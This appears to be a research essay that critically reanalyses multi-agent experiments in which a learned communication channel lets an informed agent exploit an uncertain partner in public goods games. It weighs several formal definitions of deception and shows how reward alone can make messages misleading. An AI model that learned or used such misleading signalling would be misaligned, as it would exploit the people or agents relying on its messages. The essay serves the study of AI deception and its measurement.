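Without the channel, the two agents earn almost the same on average over the four games, 7.47 coins a round for the informed agent and 7.54 for the uncertain one. With the channel, the informed agent earns 8.66, a gain of about 1.2, and the uncertain agent earns 6.86, a loss of about 0.7. The pair's total rises by about 0.5.

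Most of the uncertain agent's loss comes from the game with f = 0.5, where it used to keep its coins five times out of six. It also loses a little at f = 2.5 and f = 3.5, even though it chooses better in those games than before, because the informed agent now contributes at rates of 0.89 and 0.90 instead of every time.

That can't be exploitation, because keeping its coins at f = 3.5 costs the informed agent 3 coins. Two fully informed agents make similar slips once they have a channel (0.93 and 0.95), so the slips probably come from training with messages. The workshop paper's pseudocode passes all messages to every action network. If the informed agent's own symbol was among its inputs, the listening bias would have pushed its action to depend on that symbol.

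About 0.52 of the uncertain agent's 0.69 coins come from changes in its own choices, and the other 0.17 from changes in the informed agent's contributions. The informed agent's slips cost it 0.21 coins, so without them it would have gained about 1.4.

An honest channel would also have paid the informed agent. If the uncertain agent had contributed at 2.5 and 3.5 and nowhere else, the informed agent would have received 3.0 coins a round from its partner's contributions, compared with 2.5 without a channel. It actually received 3.9. The uncertain agent's own choices would have earned it 1.00 coin a round more than never contributing. They earned 0.54 without the channel and 0.02 with it. (The figure of 0.54 is slightly above 0.46, the most that any rule could earn from readings with σ = 2, so the table presumably carries some sampling error.)

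The agents were trained on the scaled payoffs and never saw these coin totals, and on that scale the result is harder to explain. Compared with never contributing, the uncertain agent earned 0.02 more per round without a channel and 0.10 less with one. An agent that maximized its rewards would have contributed less, but the uncertain agent had not learned to do this after 500 epochs of training.

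### Measuring the link between messages and actions

Contribution rates show that opening the channel changed behaviour. To find out whether the messages themselves did this, Orzan and colleagues computed the mutual information between messages and actions:

MI = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) · log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m)) ]

Here p(a, m) is how often action a and message m occurred together during an epoch, and p(a) and p(m) are how often each occurred overall. If messages and actions are unrelated, p(a, m) equals p(a) · p(m), so every logarithm is zero and so is the sum. If an agent contributes in half the rounds and sends symbol 3 in exactly those rounds, the mutual information is 1 bit.

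The quantity is called speaker consistency when the message and the action come from the same agent, and instantaneous coordination when they come from different agents. Both measures come from *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019).

With one uncertain agent and no noise model, instantaneous coordination was higher than in the other conditions, and the informed agent's speaker consistency was low. Orzan and colleagues infer that the uncertain agent relied on the informed agent's messages because it had no better source of information, while the informed agent did not act in line with them.

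The low speaker consistency is good evidence that the messages weren't honest information about f. The informed agent's action nearly reveals whether f is above 2, since the agent contributes at a rate of about 0.9 when f is above 2 and 0.09 or 0.17 otherwise. If it had used one symbol for the two cooperative games and another for the rest, its speaker consistency would have been about 0.48 bits, calculated from the same table. A low value therefore means that its symbols did not separate the games in which its partner should contribute from those in which it should not.

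Low speaker consistency doesn't show that the messages contradicted the actions. An agent that always sent symbol 3 before keeping its coins and symbol 7 before contributing would have perfect speaker consistency, whatever its partner took symbol 3 to mean. Whether low consistency amounts to deception depends on what the symbols had come to mean to the receiver.

Instantaneous coordination is a limited measure of the messages' influence. It is a form of mutual information, so it can't exceed the entropy of the action, which is low for an agent that contributes in 96% of rounds. By the end of training, it could have averaged at most 0.23 bits. It can also be above zero when the receiver ignores the message, because the message and the receiver's action both depend on f. If the informed agent had honestly announced whether f was above 2, and the uncertain agent had ignored it and kept to the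 contribution rates it had without a channel, instantaneous coordination would still have been 0.14 bits. Comparing the same trained agent's responses to different symbols, with its reading held fixed, would test the messages' influence more directly.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* itself warns about the other measure, speaker consistency. In its experiments, agents trained on games with payoffs that changed every round had speaker consistency well above the level of random messages. This was a strong sign of communication, but it did not show that the messages were useful to the agents.

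### Modelling the noise

In half the conditions with noise, the uncertain agents also had a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a set of numbers as a blend of several bell curves. Each agent stored the readings it received during training and fitted the model to them. The model then estimated the probability that each new reading came from each curve, and the action network received those probabilities as part of its input. Ideally, there would be one curve for each value of f, so the probabilities would directly estimate which game the agent was in.

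With two players, this nearly removed the exploitation. Opening the channel raised the uncertain agent's contribution rate by 0.11 at f = 0.5 and by 0.10 at f = 1.5. Neither rise is statistically significant, according to the journal version. By the same calculation as before, the informed agent now gains about 0.2 coins a round from the channel and the uncertain agent loses about 0.13.

The noise model that gave this protection also had drawbacks. Without a channel, the agent with the model contributed too often at low f (0.36 at f = 0.5, compared with 0.17), and its choices earned about 0.40 coins a round, compared with 0.54 for the simpler agent. It also got almost no help from its better-informed partner in the cooperative games. With the channel open, its choices earned 0.32 coins, far more than the 0.02 earned by the agent without a model but well short of the full coin that honest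 messages would have made possible. Grossi, Orzan and colleagues conclude in *Learning to Cooperate under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* that the model helps the uncertain agent resist deception but doesn't recover enough information.

It is less clear why the mixture model helps. Orzan and colleagues argue that it gives the agent additional information, which makes the agent less dependent on messages. But the model adds no new measurement of f. It only reinterprets the current reading using earlier ones, and it may do so badly here, because with σ = 2 the bell curves for the four games overlap so much that the pooled readings form a single hump. The model may have helped simply by changing the form of the input, which changed what the network could easily learn.

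### A second learning algorithm

The journal version repeats the two-player experiments with a deep Q-network, or DQN. REINFORCE adjusts the probability of each action directly, while DQN trains a network to estimate how much each action will earn. The agent takes the action with the higher estimate, except when it occasionally tries one at random. It learns from stored past rounds as well as recent ones. Orzan and colleagues also added the signalling and listening biases to DQN's losses.

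Without a channel, the DQN agents behaved much like the REINFORCE agents. The informed agent played correctly and the uncertain one mixed up the games. Opening the channel made no difference, and the deception did not appear.

The result therefore depends on the learning rule as well as on unequal knowledge. The DQN agent seems to have ignored the messages rather than detected the deception, since the channel didn't help it in the cooperative games either. This resembles babbling, in which the receiver never begins to use the messages and so can't be misled by them. One possible reason is that the agent's store of past rounds mixes messages from different stages of the sender's training, when the same symbol may have had different uses.

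Orzan and colleagues base their main conclusions on REINFORCE because earlier work on emergent communication used it and because it converged faster, particularly when agents learned messages and actions together. Those are sensible reasons for choosing an algorithm, but the negative result with the other algorithm is still just as relevant.

### When both agents are equally uncertain

In the symmetric condition, both agents have noisy readings (σ = 0.5) and send and receive messages. The channel mainly affects the mixed-motive game. With noise modelling, contributions at f = 1.5 rise from 0.15 to 0.67 in the journal version (0.16 to 0.65 in the workshop paper). Speaker consistency is higher than with one uncertain agent, and Orzan and colleagues conclude that both agents send reliable messages. In the workshop paper, each agent gains about 0.42 coins a round when it models the noise and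 0.05 when it does not.

Pooled knowledge doesn't explain this increase, because knowing f better would have made the agents contribute less. An agent with σ = 0.5 that contributes whenever its reading is above 2 will do so by mistake in about 16% of rounds at f = 1.5, which is close to what the agents did without a channel. If each could average its reading with its partner's, the mistakes would fall to about 8%. With the channel, contributions rose to two thirds. The messages must have done something other than improve the agents' estimates of f, such as letting them coordinate on contributing together, which earns them 6 coins each instead of 4.

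Two fully informed agents also contributed more at f = 1.5 once they could exchange messages, up from 0.02 to 0.32, although neither had anything to tell the other about f. The journal version tests this with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, and finds a significant difference at f = 1.5 but not in the other three games. Noise and communication together produced twice as much cooperation in the mixed-motive game as communication with perfect information. Orzan and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

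### Three players

With three players, contributing pays only when f is above 3. Orzan and colleagues used six values of f from 0.5 to 5.5, three on each side of that line. In the asymmetric condition, one informed agent sends messages to two uncertain partners with σ = 2. The workshop paper gives these rates, again without and then with the channel:

| f | All informed | Two uncertain: informed agent | Two uncertain: uncertain agents | Two uncertain, noise modelled: informed agent | Two uncertain, noise modelled: uncertain agents | All uncertain (σ = 1), noise modelled |
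|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 → 0.10 | 0.11 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.54 | 0.15 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.77 | 0.01 → 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.00 → 0.16 | 0.12 → 0.02 | 0.39 → 0.58 | 0.15 → 0.11 | 0.40 → 0.81 | 0.07 → 0.75 |
| 2.5 | 0.11 → 0.21 | 0.24 → 0.14 | 0.39 → 0.60 | 0.25 → 0.19 | 0.44 → 0.82 | 0.37 → 0.78 |
| 3.5 | 0.95 → 0.33 | 0.60 → 0.78 | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.62 → 0.56 | 0.53 → 0.86 | 0.63 → 0.80 |
| 4.5 | 1.00 → 0.68 | 0.66 → 0.97 | 0.48 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.58 → 0.86 | 0.88 → 0.81 |
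| 5.5 | 1.00 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.97 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.69 → 0.86 | 0.97 → 0.82 |

The uncertain agents contribute more in all six games when they receive messages, including the three in which they lose by doing so. In the workshop paper, Orzan and colleagues interpret this as the same deception they found with two players. In the journal version, they conclude that deception is most likely not happening. The informed agent's speaker consistency is low, as before, but the uncertain agents' instantaneous coordination also becomes very low during training, which suggests that they have learned to ignore the messages. The messages would then act as random noise in the input to the action networks. Orzan and colleagues say it is still unclear why such noise would increase contributions.

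The gains and losses also look different from those with two players. Calculated from the table, the informed agent gains about 1.7 coins a round from the channel, but each uncertain agent also gains about 1.3. The uncertain agents' own choices become slightly worse (by 0.06 coins), but they still gain overall because the other two players contribute more. They lose at f = 0.5 and 1.5 and gain in the other games, although the journal version also reports a loss at f = 2.5.

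Much of that benefit comes from the informed agent, whose behaviour without the channel is hard to explain. At f = 5.5, contributing earns it 3.3 coins whatever the others do, and it knows f exactly, yet it contributed only 67% of the time. With the channel, it contributed 97% of the time. Some of the training runs without a channel had probably not converged, so the comparison mixes the effect of messages with the effect of poor training.

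Modelling noise with the mixture model isn't a general defence, because it protected the uncertain agent with two players but makes the uncertain agents contribute even more with three. In the three games where contributing is a mistake, their contribution rates rise to around 0.8, from 0.54 to 0.60 without the model. Because of the channel, each uncertain agent then loses about 0.20 coins a round through its own choices, while the informed agent gains about 2.3.

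When all three agents are uncertain and model the noise, the journal version reports that the channel raises contributions from 0.02 to 0.77 at f = 0.5, from 0.04 to 0.78 at f = 1.5 and from 0.37 to 0.81 at f = 2.5. Orzan and colleagues present this as helping cooperation. At f = 0.5, however, multiplying the pot shrinks it, so the higher contributions leave each player about 1.5 coins worse off. In the workshop table, the same agents also contribute less at f = 4.5 and f = 5.5 than without messages, and over all six games the channel gains each agent less than 0.1 coins a round.

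The three fully informed players do much worse with a channel. Their contribution rate at f = 3.5 falls from 0.95 to 0.33, and the average loss over the six games is about 2.5 coins per player per round. The workshop text describes the three-player results as consistent with the two-player ones. The journal version acknowledges the drop and suggests that three unnecessary messages made it harder for the networks to pick out the useful input. If so, a channel can change contribution rates substantially without conveying anything, which matters for the two-player result too. The main reason to treat the two-player case differently is its higher instantaneous coordination.

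### What differs besides the asymmetry

Orzan and colleagues conclude that communication helps the group when all agents are equally uncertain and leads to deception when they are not. However, the conditions they compare also differ in how uncertain the agents are and who can send messages. With two players, the uncertain agent in the asymmetric condition has σ = 2 and the channel runs one way, while both agents in the symmetric condition have σ = 0.5 and the channel runs both ways. With three players, the asymmetric condition has σ = 2 and a one-way channel, while the symmetric condition has σ = 1 and messages from everyone. The journal version keeps all these settings, so it does not separate their effects.

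The difference in noise could matter a good deal. Honest messages are much less useful to an agent with σ = 0.5 than to one with σ = 2, so the agents in the symmetric condition had little need for advice about f and might have resisted a fully informed sender just as well. The direction of the channel could also matter, because an agent that only receives messages can't influence its partner, whereas two agents that both send messages can settle on contributing together.

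The tables also give a single average contribution rate for agents with the same level of noise, which could hide one agent exploiting another. An average of 0.65 at f = 1.5 could come from two agents that each contribute about two thirds of the time, or from runs in which one agent always contributes and the other exploits it by contributing only 30% of the time.

None of this affects the comparison within the asymmetric condition, where σ is 2 both with and without the channel. There, opening the channel and adding its accompanying training terms together raised the uncertain agent's contributions in the games where it loses by contributing. Attributing the harm to unequal knowledge would require testing the two missing combinations, one in which two agents with σ = 2 exchange messages and one in which an informed agent sends one-way messages to a partner with σ = 0.5.

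## When a learned message counts as deceptive

The uncertain agent in the two-player experiment contributed in at least 95% of rounds when the channel was open, even in games where contributing cost it coins. Orzan and colleagues call this deception. The word usually implies someone who knows the truth and means to hide it, but the informed agent is a small neural network that turns a number into a symbol. Economists and philosophers have proposed less demanding definitions, but these conflict even in simple cases.

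Four cases show the differences, all using the games with f = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, each equally likely. The receiver has no reading of its own except in the experiment.

- A constant sender uses symbol 3 in every game. The receiver has learned that the symbols carry no news and responds to all of them in the same way.
- A pooling sender uses symbol 3 when f is 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, and symbol 7 when f is 0.5. The receiver contributes after symbol 3, which earns it a coin on average but loses it a coin when f is 1.5.
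- A helpful false message reaches a receiver that is too cautious and contributes only when it is fairly sure that f is 3.5. The sender normally uses symbol 3 for 3.5 and symbol 5 for 2.5, but in one out of five rounds with f = 2.5 it sends symbol 3. The receiver then contributes and gains a coin it would have missed.
- In the public goods result, the uncertain agent contributes in nearly every round, whatever f is.

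### Lying, deception, damage and bluffing

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines these four terms separately. In his model, some messages are accepted to mean that the state belongs to a certain set. Such a message is a lie if the sender knows the state is outside the set. It doesn't matter whether the listener believes the message or who gains from it.

Some philosophers also require an intention to deceive. Sobel cites a study in which Coleman and Kay asked people to judge eight stories that varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most.

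A learned symbol has no accepted meaning, so by this definition it is neither true nor a lie. If a symbol gets its meaning from use, and symbol 3 means only "this is one of the games in which I send symbol 3", then it is true whenever the sender uses it. It could be a lie only if its meaning came from an earlier pattern of use that both agents had come to rely on.

Deception does not need an accepted meaning, but it does need a receiver whose beliefs respond to messages. Let μ(· | m) be the receiver's probabilities for the states after message m. Message m is deceptive in state θ if the sender could have sent another message n for which

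μ(· | m) = p · μ(· | n) + (1 − p) · ρ

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, μ(θ | n) is above zero, and ρ gives the true state θ no probability. In words, m leaves the receiver with the beliefs it would have had after n, diluted with belief in false states.

The helpful false message fits this definition. When f is 2.5, symbol 5 would have made the receiver certain of that value. Symbol 3 comes from f = 3.5 five times as often as from f = 2.5, so the true value has a probability of only 1/6 after symbol 3. Here p is 1/6, and ρ puts all its weight on 3.5.

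The constant sender deceives nobody, because its receiver would have believed the same thing after any symbol. Sobel considers it essential to any notion of deception that a receiver that ignores messages can't be deceived. A sender can still lie without deceiving, as when a low-ability Sally claims high ability to an employer who expects that claim from everyone.

The pooling sender doesn't deceive either. When f is 1.5, its only alternative is symbol 7, which would have convinced the receiver that f was 0.5.

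A message is damaging if another available message would have led the receiver to an action that gave it a higher payoff in the true state. When f is 1.5, the pooling sender's message is damaging because symbol 7 would have saved the receiver a coin, though only by giving it a false belief. This receiver still gains from the channel on average, so a channel can be useful even if its messages are damaging in some states.

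A helpful false message is deceptive but not damaging. Sobel gives the example of a doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis out of kindness.

A bluff is a deceptive act that the sender would not have chosen if the receiver had known the state. For example, a poker player with a weak hand might make a large bet that would lose money against an opponent who could see the cards. Cheap talk can't be a bluff in this sense, because a receiver that already knew f would act the same way after every symbol, and the sender would have no reason to prefer a different one. None of the four cases involves a bluff, provided the sender also makes the best choice with its own coins.

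### Misleading signals that benefit the sender

Biologists describe some insects as deceptive even though the insects probably don't intend to affect anyone's beliefs. In 2010, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a formal definition of deception that covers such cases. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, agree with his general idea that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits the sender, but reject the details of his definition.

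Skyrms calls a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. These probabilities come from how often the sender uses the signal in each state, so the definition doesn't require the receiver to have a mind. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically and gains from it at the receiver's expense. Skyrms measures both the gain and the loss against what would have happened if the receiver had known the state.

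By this definition, the pooling sender is deceptive when f is 1.5. Symbol 3 raises the receiver's probability for each of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 from 1/4 to 1/3, though 2.5 and 3.5 are false. The sender gets 3 coins that an informed receiver would not have given it, and the receiver loses 1.

Fallis and Lewis reply with the example of a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third cup and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even for the empty one. Skyrms's test counts this as misleading, although you have learned something. Fallis and Lewis therefore call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. By this definition, the pooling sender's symbol is not misleading, because it only rules out a false value.

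Researchers have not agreed on how to measure accuracy, and the choice can change whether a message counts as misleading. Suppose the sender always uses symbol 3 at 2.5 and 3.5, never at 0.5, and in a share x of the rounds at 1.5. After the symbol, the probability of 1.5 is x/(2 + x), compared with 1/4 beforehand. The logarithmic measure depends only on the probability of the true state, so under it the symbol is misleading at f = 1.5 when x is below 2/3. The Brier measure adds up the squared errors over all the states, which raises the limit to about 0.83. On either measure, a sender that exploits the receiver in half of the rounds at 1.5 misleads it, but one that does so in all of them does not.

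Fallis and Lewis accept such a consequence for fireflies. A female of the genus *Photuris* can imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the male that answers. When the imitation was new, the signal made a *Photinus* female seem much more likely than a *Photuris* one. At equilibrium, it raises the probability of both in proportion, so Fallis and Lewis no longer count it as misleading or deceptive, though they admit it seems deceptive. Some researchers instead count a signal as deceptive if it merely prevents the receiver from becoming better informed. This definition would include the fireflies' signal, but it would also make withholding information a form of deception.

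Fallis and Lewis also change what it means for the sender to benefit. In one of their examples, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, compared with 0 if the receiver had known the state, so it is beneficial by Skyrms's test. But another signal would have earned 12 without misleading anyone, so the sender may have chosen the misleading one by mistake. Fallis and Lewis require a benefit that explains why the sender keeps using the signal. The signal might be part of an equilibrium, or it might earn more than the sender's average in that state, so that evolution makes it more common. REINFORCE favours messages that earn more than average, much as evolution does.

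This version also covers misleading messages that result from a shortage of symbols. In another of their examples, the sender has three states to report but only two signals. In one state, the sender would earn 10 if the receiver knew the truth, but neither signal can convey it. The sender earns 2 from an honest but vague signal and 5 from a false one, so evolution favours the false one. Skyrms's test does not count this as deception, because the sender would have done better with an informed receiver. Learned channels usually have a fixed set of symbols, so they could develop misleading messages in the same way even if the sender would rather be understood.

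Finally, Fallis and Lewis drop the requirement that the receiver end up worse off. People tell white lies for the listener's benefit, and harm to the receiver doesn't explain why the sender uses a signal. The helpful false message is therefore deceptive by their definition but not by Skyrms's.

### Deceptive signals in a fair arrangement

Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects to judging signals one at a time. He uses a game that Skyrms had used to illustrate deception, with three equally likely states and these payoffs, the sender's first:

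| State | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In states 1 and 2, the sender wants act 3, while the receiver would rather know the state and choose the matching act. The two players can settle this conflict in different ways, which give the following average payoffs:

| Arrangement | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
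| No messages (receiver always chooses act 2) | 4.00 | 6.67 |
| Sender uses one signal for states 1 and 2 | 10.00 | 8.67 |
| Midpoint | 7.33 | 9.33 |
| Receiver learns enough to choose its best act | 4.67 | 10.00 |

Martínez treats the sender and receiver as jointly designing a channel that has to serve them both. At the midpoint, each has moved halfway from its own best arrangement to the other's. One way to reach this midpoint is a signal for act 3 that the sender uses 70% of the time in state 1 and 30% in state 2. When the receiver gets this signal in state 2, the probability it assigns to the true state falls from 33% to 30%. The sender gets 10 instead of 2, and the receiver gets 8 instead of 10.

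The signal is therefore deceptive by Skyrms's definition. Martínez points out that it is also misleading by the standard measures of accuracy. It meets Fallis and Lewis's condition on benefit too, since it earns the sender more than its average of 4.4 in that state. Yet two fully cooperative designers could have chosen this arrangement as a fair compromise.

Martínez adds that any manipulation works in both directions, because the receiver can influence the sender by refusing to choose certain acts. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, a blog post, accepts his analysis but still calls individual signals deceptive. It distinguishes messages shaped to inform a decision from messages shaped to control it. The distinction is reasonable but may be hard to apply to agents that learn both their messages and their responses from reward.

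Martínez's argument is a good reason not to infer exploitation from a single misleading signal, but it is less useful for defending the public goods result. Martínez's receiver gains from the channel under every arrangement in the table, whereas the uncertain agent in the public goods case did worse with the channel than without it.

### What intention could mean for a small network

Under the traditional definition of deception, the deceiver must intentionally cause a false belief. Ward and colleagues adapted this definition to artificial agents in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Under their version, agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the proposition although it is false, and S does not believe the proposition. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) restates this version.

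This account defines belief by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false. Suppose an attacker would hold back if it saw that the defender was strong, and attack if it saw that the defender was weak. If it holds back against a weak defender, it falsely believes that the defender is strong.

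The test is easy to apply to a network, but it can't distinguish a belief from a sensible bet. The pooling sender's receiver contributes after symbol 3, just as it would if it had observed that f was above 2. It therefore counts as believing that f is above 2, although the odds of that are only two to one. When f is 1.5, this belief is false, and the sender keeps its own coins, which shows that it doesn't share the belief. If the sender intended the receiver to believe this, the message counts as deceptive, although neither Sobel nor Fallis and Lewis would call it that.

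Intention is harder to test. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* follows earlier work in treating a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions affected the world differently. A similar test for intention could check whether the informed agent would stop sending an encouraging symbol at low f if the symbol no longer affected its partner's contributions.

If the partner stopped responding to the symbol during training, the agent would probably stop sending it. The symbol earns coins only through the partner's response, so without that response only the signalling bias would still shape its use. After training, the network would keep sending the symbol regardless. Its message network receives f and nothing about what the partner currently believes. Any intention here belongs to the network and its learning rule together, and it is much more limited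 than a human liar's because it requires no idea of the partner's mind.

Many AI researchers define deception without referring to intention. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) argues for this because it is hard to attribute intent to existing systems, and *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) gives a similar reason. Such definitions still have to separate deception from error. *AI Deception* (2023) looks for false beliefs that are systematically, not coincidentally, related to an outcome the system's training promotes. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), requires the receiver's belief to differ from the sender's own, but that belief can be true.

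This approach suits the public goods agents better than asking about intention. The sender's learning rule reinforces any message that brings in more of its partner's coins, which is enough to make a misleading message more than an accident. Calling the messages deceptive still requires evidence that they misled the partner.

### The verdict on the public goods result

At least two patterns of symbols and responses would fit the published contribution rates. The uncertain agent may have learned to contribute after every symbol. Or it may have learned to contribute after symbol 3 and keep its coins after symbol 7, with the informed agent almost always sending symbol 3.

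If the partner contributed after every symbol, no message could have led it to a better choice. The messages were then not damaging by Sobel's definition, and they were not deceptive either if the choice of symbol did not affect the partner's beliefs. The listening bias allows this outcome because it does not require different responses to different symbols. If the partner would have kept its coins after symbol 7, believing that f was low, then sending symbol 3 at f = 0.5 was deceptive, and it was also damaging because symbol 7 would have saved the partner 3 coins.

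Orzan and colleagues use a different baseline, comparing an open channel with a closed one. Sobel considers a similar baseline, the receiver's beliefs before any message, but rejects it because a message could then count as deceptive even when the receiver ignored it or the sender had no better message to send. These are good reasons not to blame the sender, but someone deciding whether to give agents a channel would still want to know that the uncertain agent did better without one.

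If the uncertain agent contributed only after symbol 3, its partner must have sent that symbol in at least 95% of rounds in every game, so the symbol carried almost no information. By the contribution rates, it would have lowered the probability of f = 0.5 only from 25% to 24.7%. Under the probability-based definitions of Skyrms and of Fallis and Lewis, it would therefore have been barely misleading by the end of training. As with the fireflies, it could have been much more misleading earlier, if the sender at first used it mainly in the cooperative games.

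A stricter definition fits the result better. Sobel quotes Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who define deception as inducing false beliefs through communication and exploiting them, where a belief is false only if it is inconsistent with the prior information and the sender's actual strategy. With the channel, the uncertain agent earned almost nothing, much less than when it relied on its own reading. It acted as though the messages were much better evidence than they were, and its partner gained from this.

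That judgment depends on inferring beliefs from actions. An agent that had not finished learning, or that contributed because of the listening bias, would act the same way.

The intention-based definition is also hard to apply to this agent. To have a belief about whether f is above 2, the agent must be disposed to act differently when it observes that f is below 2. With the channel open, its reading of f barely affected its actions, so the trained network might have contributed even after an exact reading of 0.5. In that case, it had no belief about whether f was above 2. If the test allows retraining with exact readings, the agent would probably learn to keep its coins when f is low, and it would then count as having a false belief.

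The table gives the verdicts for the games in which the message is in doubt.

| Definition | Constant sender | Pooling sender (f = 1.5) | Helpful false message (f = 2.5) | Public goods result (f = 0.5 or 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie (Sobel) | No | No | No | No |
| Deception (Sobel) | No | No | Yes | If another symbol would have left more accurate beliefs |
| Damage (Sobel) | No | Yes | No | If another symbol would have made the receiver keep its coins |
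| Bluff (Sobel) | No | No | No | No |
| Deception (Skyrms) | No | Yes | No | Barely, if at all, by the end; perhaps earlier |
| Deception (Fallis and Lewis) | No | No | Yes | Barely, if at all, by the end; perhaps earlier |
| Deception (Kartik and colleagues) | No | No | No | Probably |
| Deception (Ward and colleagues) | No | If intended | If intended | If intended, and if the receiver has a belief about f |

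### What the experiment's measures establish

Orzan and colleagues base their case partly on the informed agent's low speaker consistency, meaning that its messages did not predict its own actions. This does not establish that the messages were misleading about f. Suppose the agent used the accurate but useless code mentioned earlier, with one symbol for f = 0.5 or 3.5 and another for 1.5 or 2.5. It would contribute about half the time after either symbol (49.5% and 53%, from the published rates), so its speaker consistency would be about 0.001 bits, but neither Sobel nor Fallis and Lewis would call these symbols deceptive.

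High speaker consistency also doesn't show that messages help the partner. In 2019, *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* described an experiment in which each agent's message was replaced by a random one before the partner saw it, so the messages could not have helped anyone. In the smallest games, speaker consistency was still 0.198, almost the same as the 0.202 found with intact messages.

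This happened because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its message and its action, so the two were related even when the part that produced messages received no training. With separate networks, speaker consistency fell to 0.028. Orzan and colleagues used separate networks, which makes this error unlikely in their experiment.

The 2019 paper distinguishes positive signalling, in which messages depend on what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what the receiver does. Deception needs both. Instantaneous coordination, which was high for the uncertain agent, is a measure meant to detect positive listening, but it averages over situations. If a symbol makes a receiver contribute in some situations and keep its coins in others, the two effects can cancel out in the average.

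A more direct measure, the causal influence of communication, is how much the receiver's action changes when the message is changed and the receiver's other inputs are held fixed. By this measure, messages in the 2019 experiments had almost no effect on the receiver's action in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

Two tables would supply the data missing from the public goods result. The first would show how often the informed agent sent each symbol at each value of f, separately for each training run and at several points during training. The second would show how often the uncertain agent contributed after each symbol, with its reading held fixed. Researchers could also study the uncertain agent's beliefs by training a separate predictor to estimate f from its network's internal activity, although the network may not use all the information the predictor finds.

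If replacing symbol 3 with symbol 7 made the uncertain agent keep its coins at low f, the informed agent's choice of symbol caused the loss. If the uncertain agent contributed after every symbol, the loss came from training with a channel, and the informed agent could not have prevented it by sending a different symbol.

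## Whether reward alone produces misleading messages, and whether they last

When the uncertain agent trained with a channel, training on its own reward should have led it to keep its coins at low f, while the listening bias rewarded it for letting messages change its action. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Two ways to separate them are to work out what reward would do by itself and to look at experiments in which the receiver learns faster, at a similar pace, or not at all.

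### How a useful message becomes a misleading one

Take the four public goods games again, with a receiver that has no reading of f. Both players learn from coins by the plain policy-gradient rule, without added biases. The symbols mean nothing at first, but suppose the receiver happens to contribute slightly more often after symbol 3 than after symbol 7. Each contribution brings the sender 2f coins, so in a given state the parameter behind the sender's use of symbol 3 changes, on average, by

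α · s(1 − s) · 2f · (r₃ − r₇)

Here s is the current probability of symbol 3 in that state, and r₃ and r₇ are the receiver's probabilities of contributing after the two symbols.

The change is positive in every state, so the sender never gains reward by saving symbol 3 for the cooperative games. But it learns seven times as fast at f = 3.5, where a contribution brings it 7 coins, as at f = 0.5, where a contribution brings it 1, so it adopts symbol 3 soonest in the games where the receiver should contribute. The table shows this process, assuming for simplicity that r₃ − r₇ stays constant.

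| Stage | Symbol 3 at f = 0.5 | at f = 1.5 | at f = 2.5 | at f = 3.5 | Receiver's average return from contributing after symbol 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Early | 60% | 75% | 83% | 88% | +0.31 |
| Later | 88% | 96% | 98% | 99% | +0.09 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

In the early stage, symbol 3 indicates that contributing is worthwhile, although nothing in the sender's reward favours honesty. The receiver gains 0.31 coins on average by contributing after symbol 3 and loses 0.99 by contributing after symbol 7. It therefore learns from its own reward to contribute after symbol 3 and not after symbol 7, which makes symbol 3 more valuable to the sender in every game. The sender continues to adopt symbol 3 at f = 1.5 and f = 0.5 by the same rule as before, without ever switching from honesty to dishonesty.

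The receiver should then respond less to symbol 3, because contributing after it earns less as the sender uses it more often in the bad games. In this example, however, the return never falls below zero, so the receiver has no reason to stop contributing unless it has a better alternative, such as relying on its own reading of f.

Orzan and colleagues used scaled rewards, which make the early stage less favourable. On that scale, the sender learns only 2.5 times as fast in the best games as in the worst. A receiver without a reading would lose by contributing after symbol 3 at every stage, with a loss of about 0.08 at the best stage and 0.11 at the end. The uncertain agent had a reading, so it could still gain by contributing when both the reading and the symbol were favourable.

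### What can slow the receiver's correction

Noisy feedback is probably not the main obstacle. If the informed agent plays every game correctly, an uncertain agent that always contributes earns scaled rewards between 0.2 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.35, so an average loss of 0.11 is hard to detect in a few rounds. But an agent that contributes 95% of the time would need only about 150 rounds for the difference between its two actions to reach two standard errors, and training lasted much longer.

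A policy that has become nearly certain also changes slowly. The expected policy-gradient step contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of contributing, and this factor falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to about 0.05 when p is 0.95. A single-parameter agent losing 0.11 a round would take about 230/α updates to go from 95% down to 50%, where α is the learning rate. That is 2,300 updates if α is 0.1. The workshop training lasted 500 epochs. A real network has many parameters and may move faster, so this is only a rough sign that training could have ended before the correction was complete.

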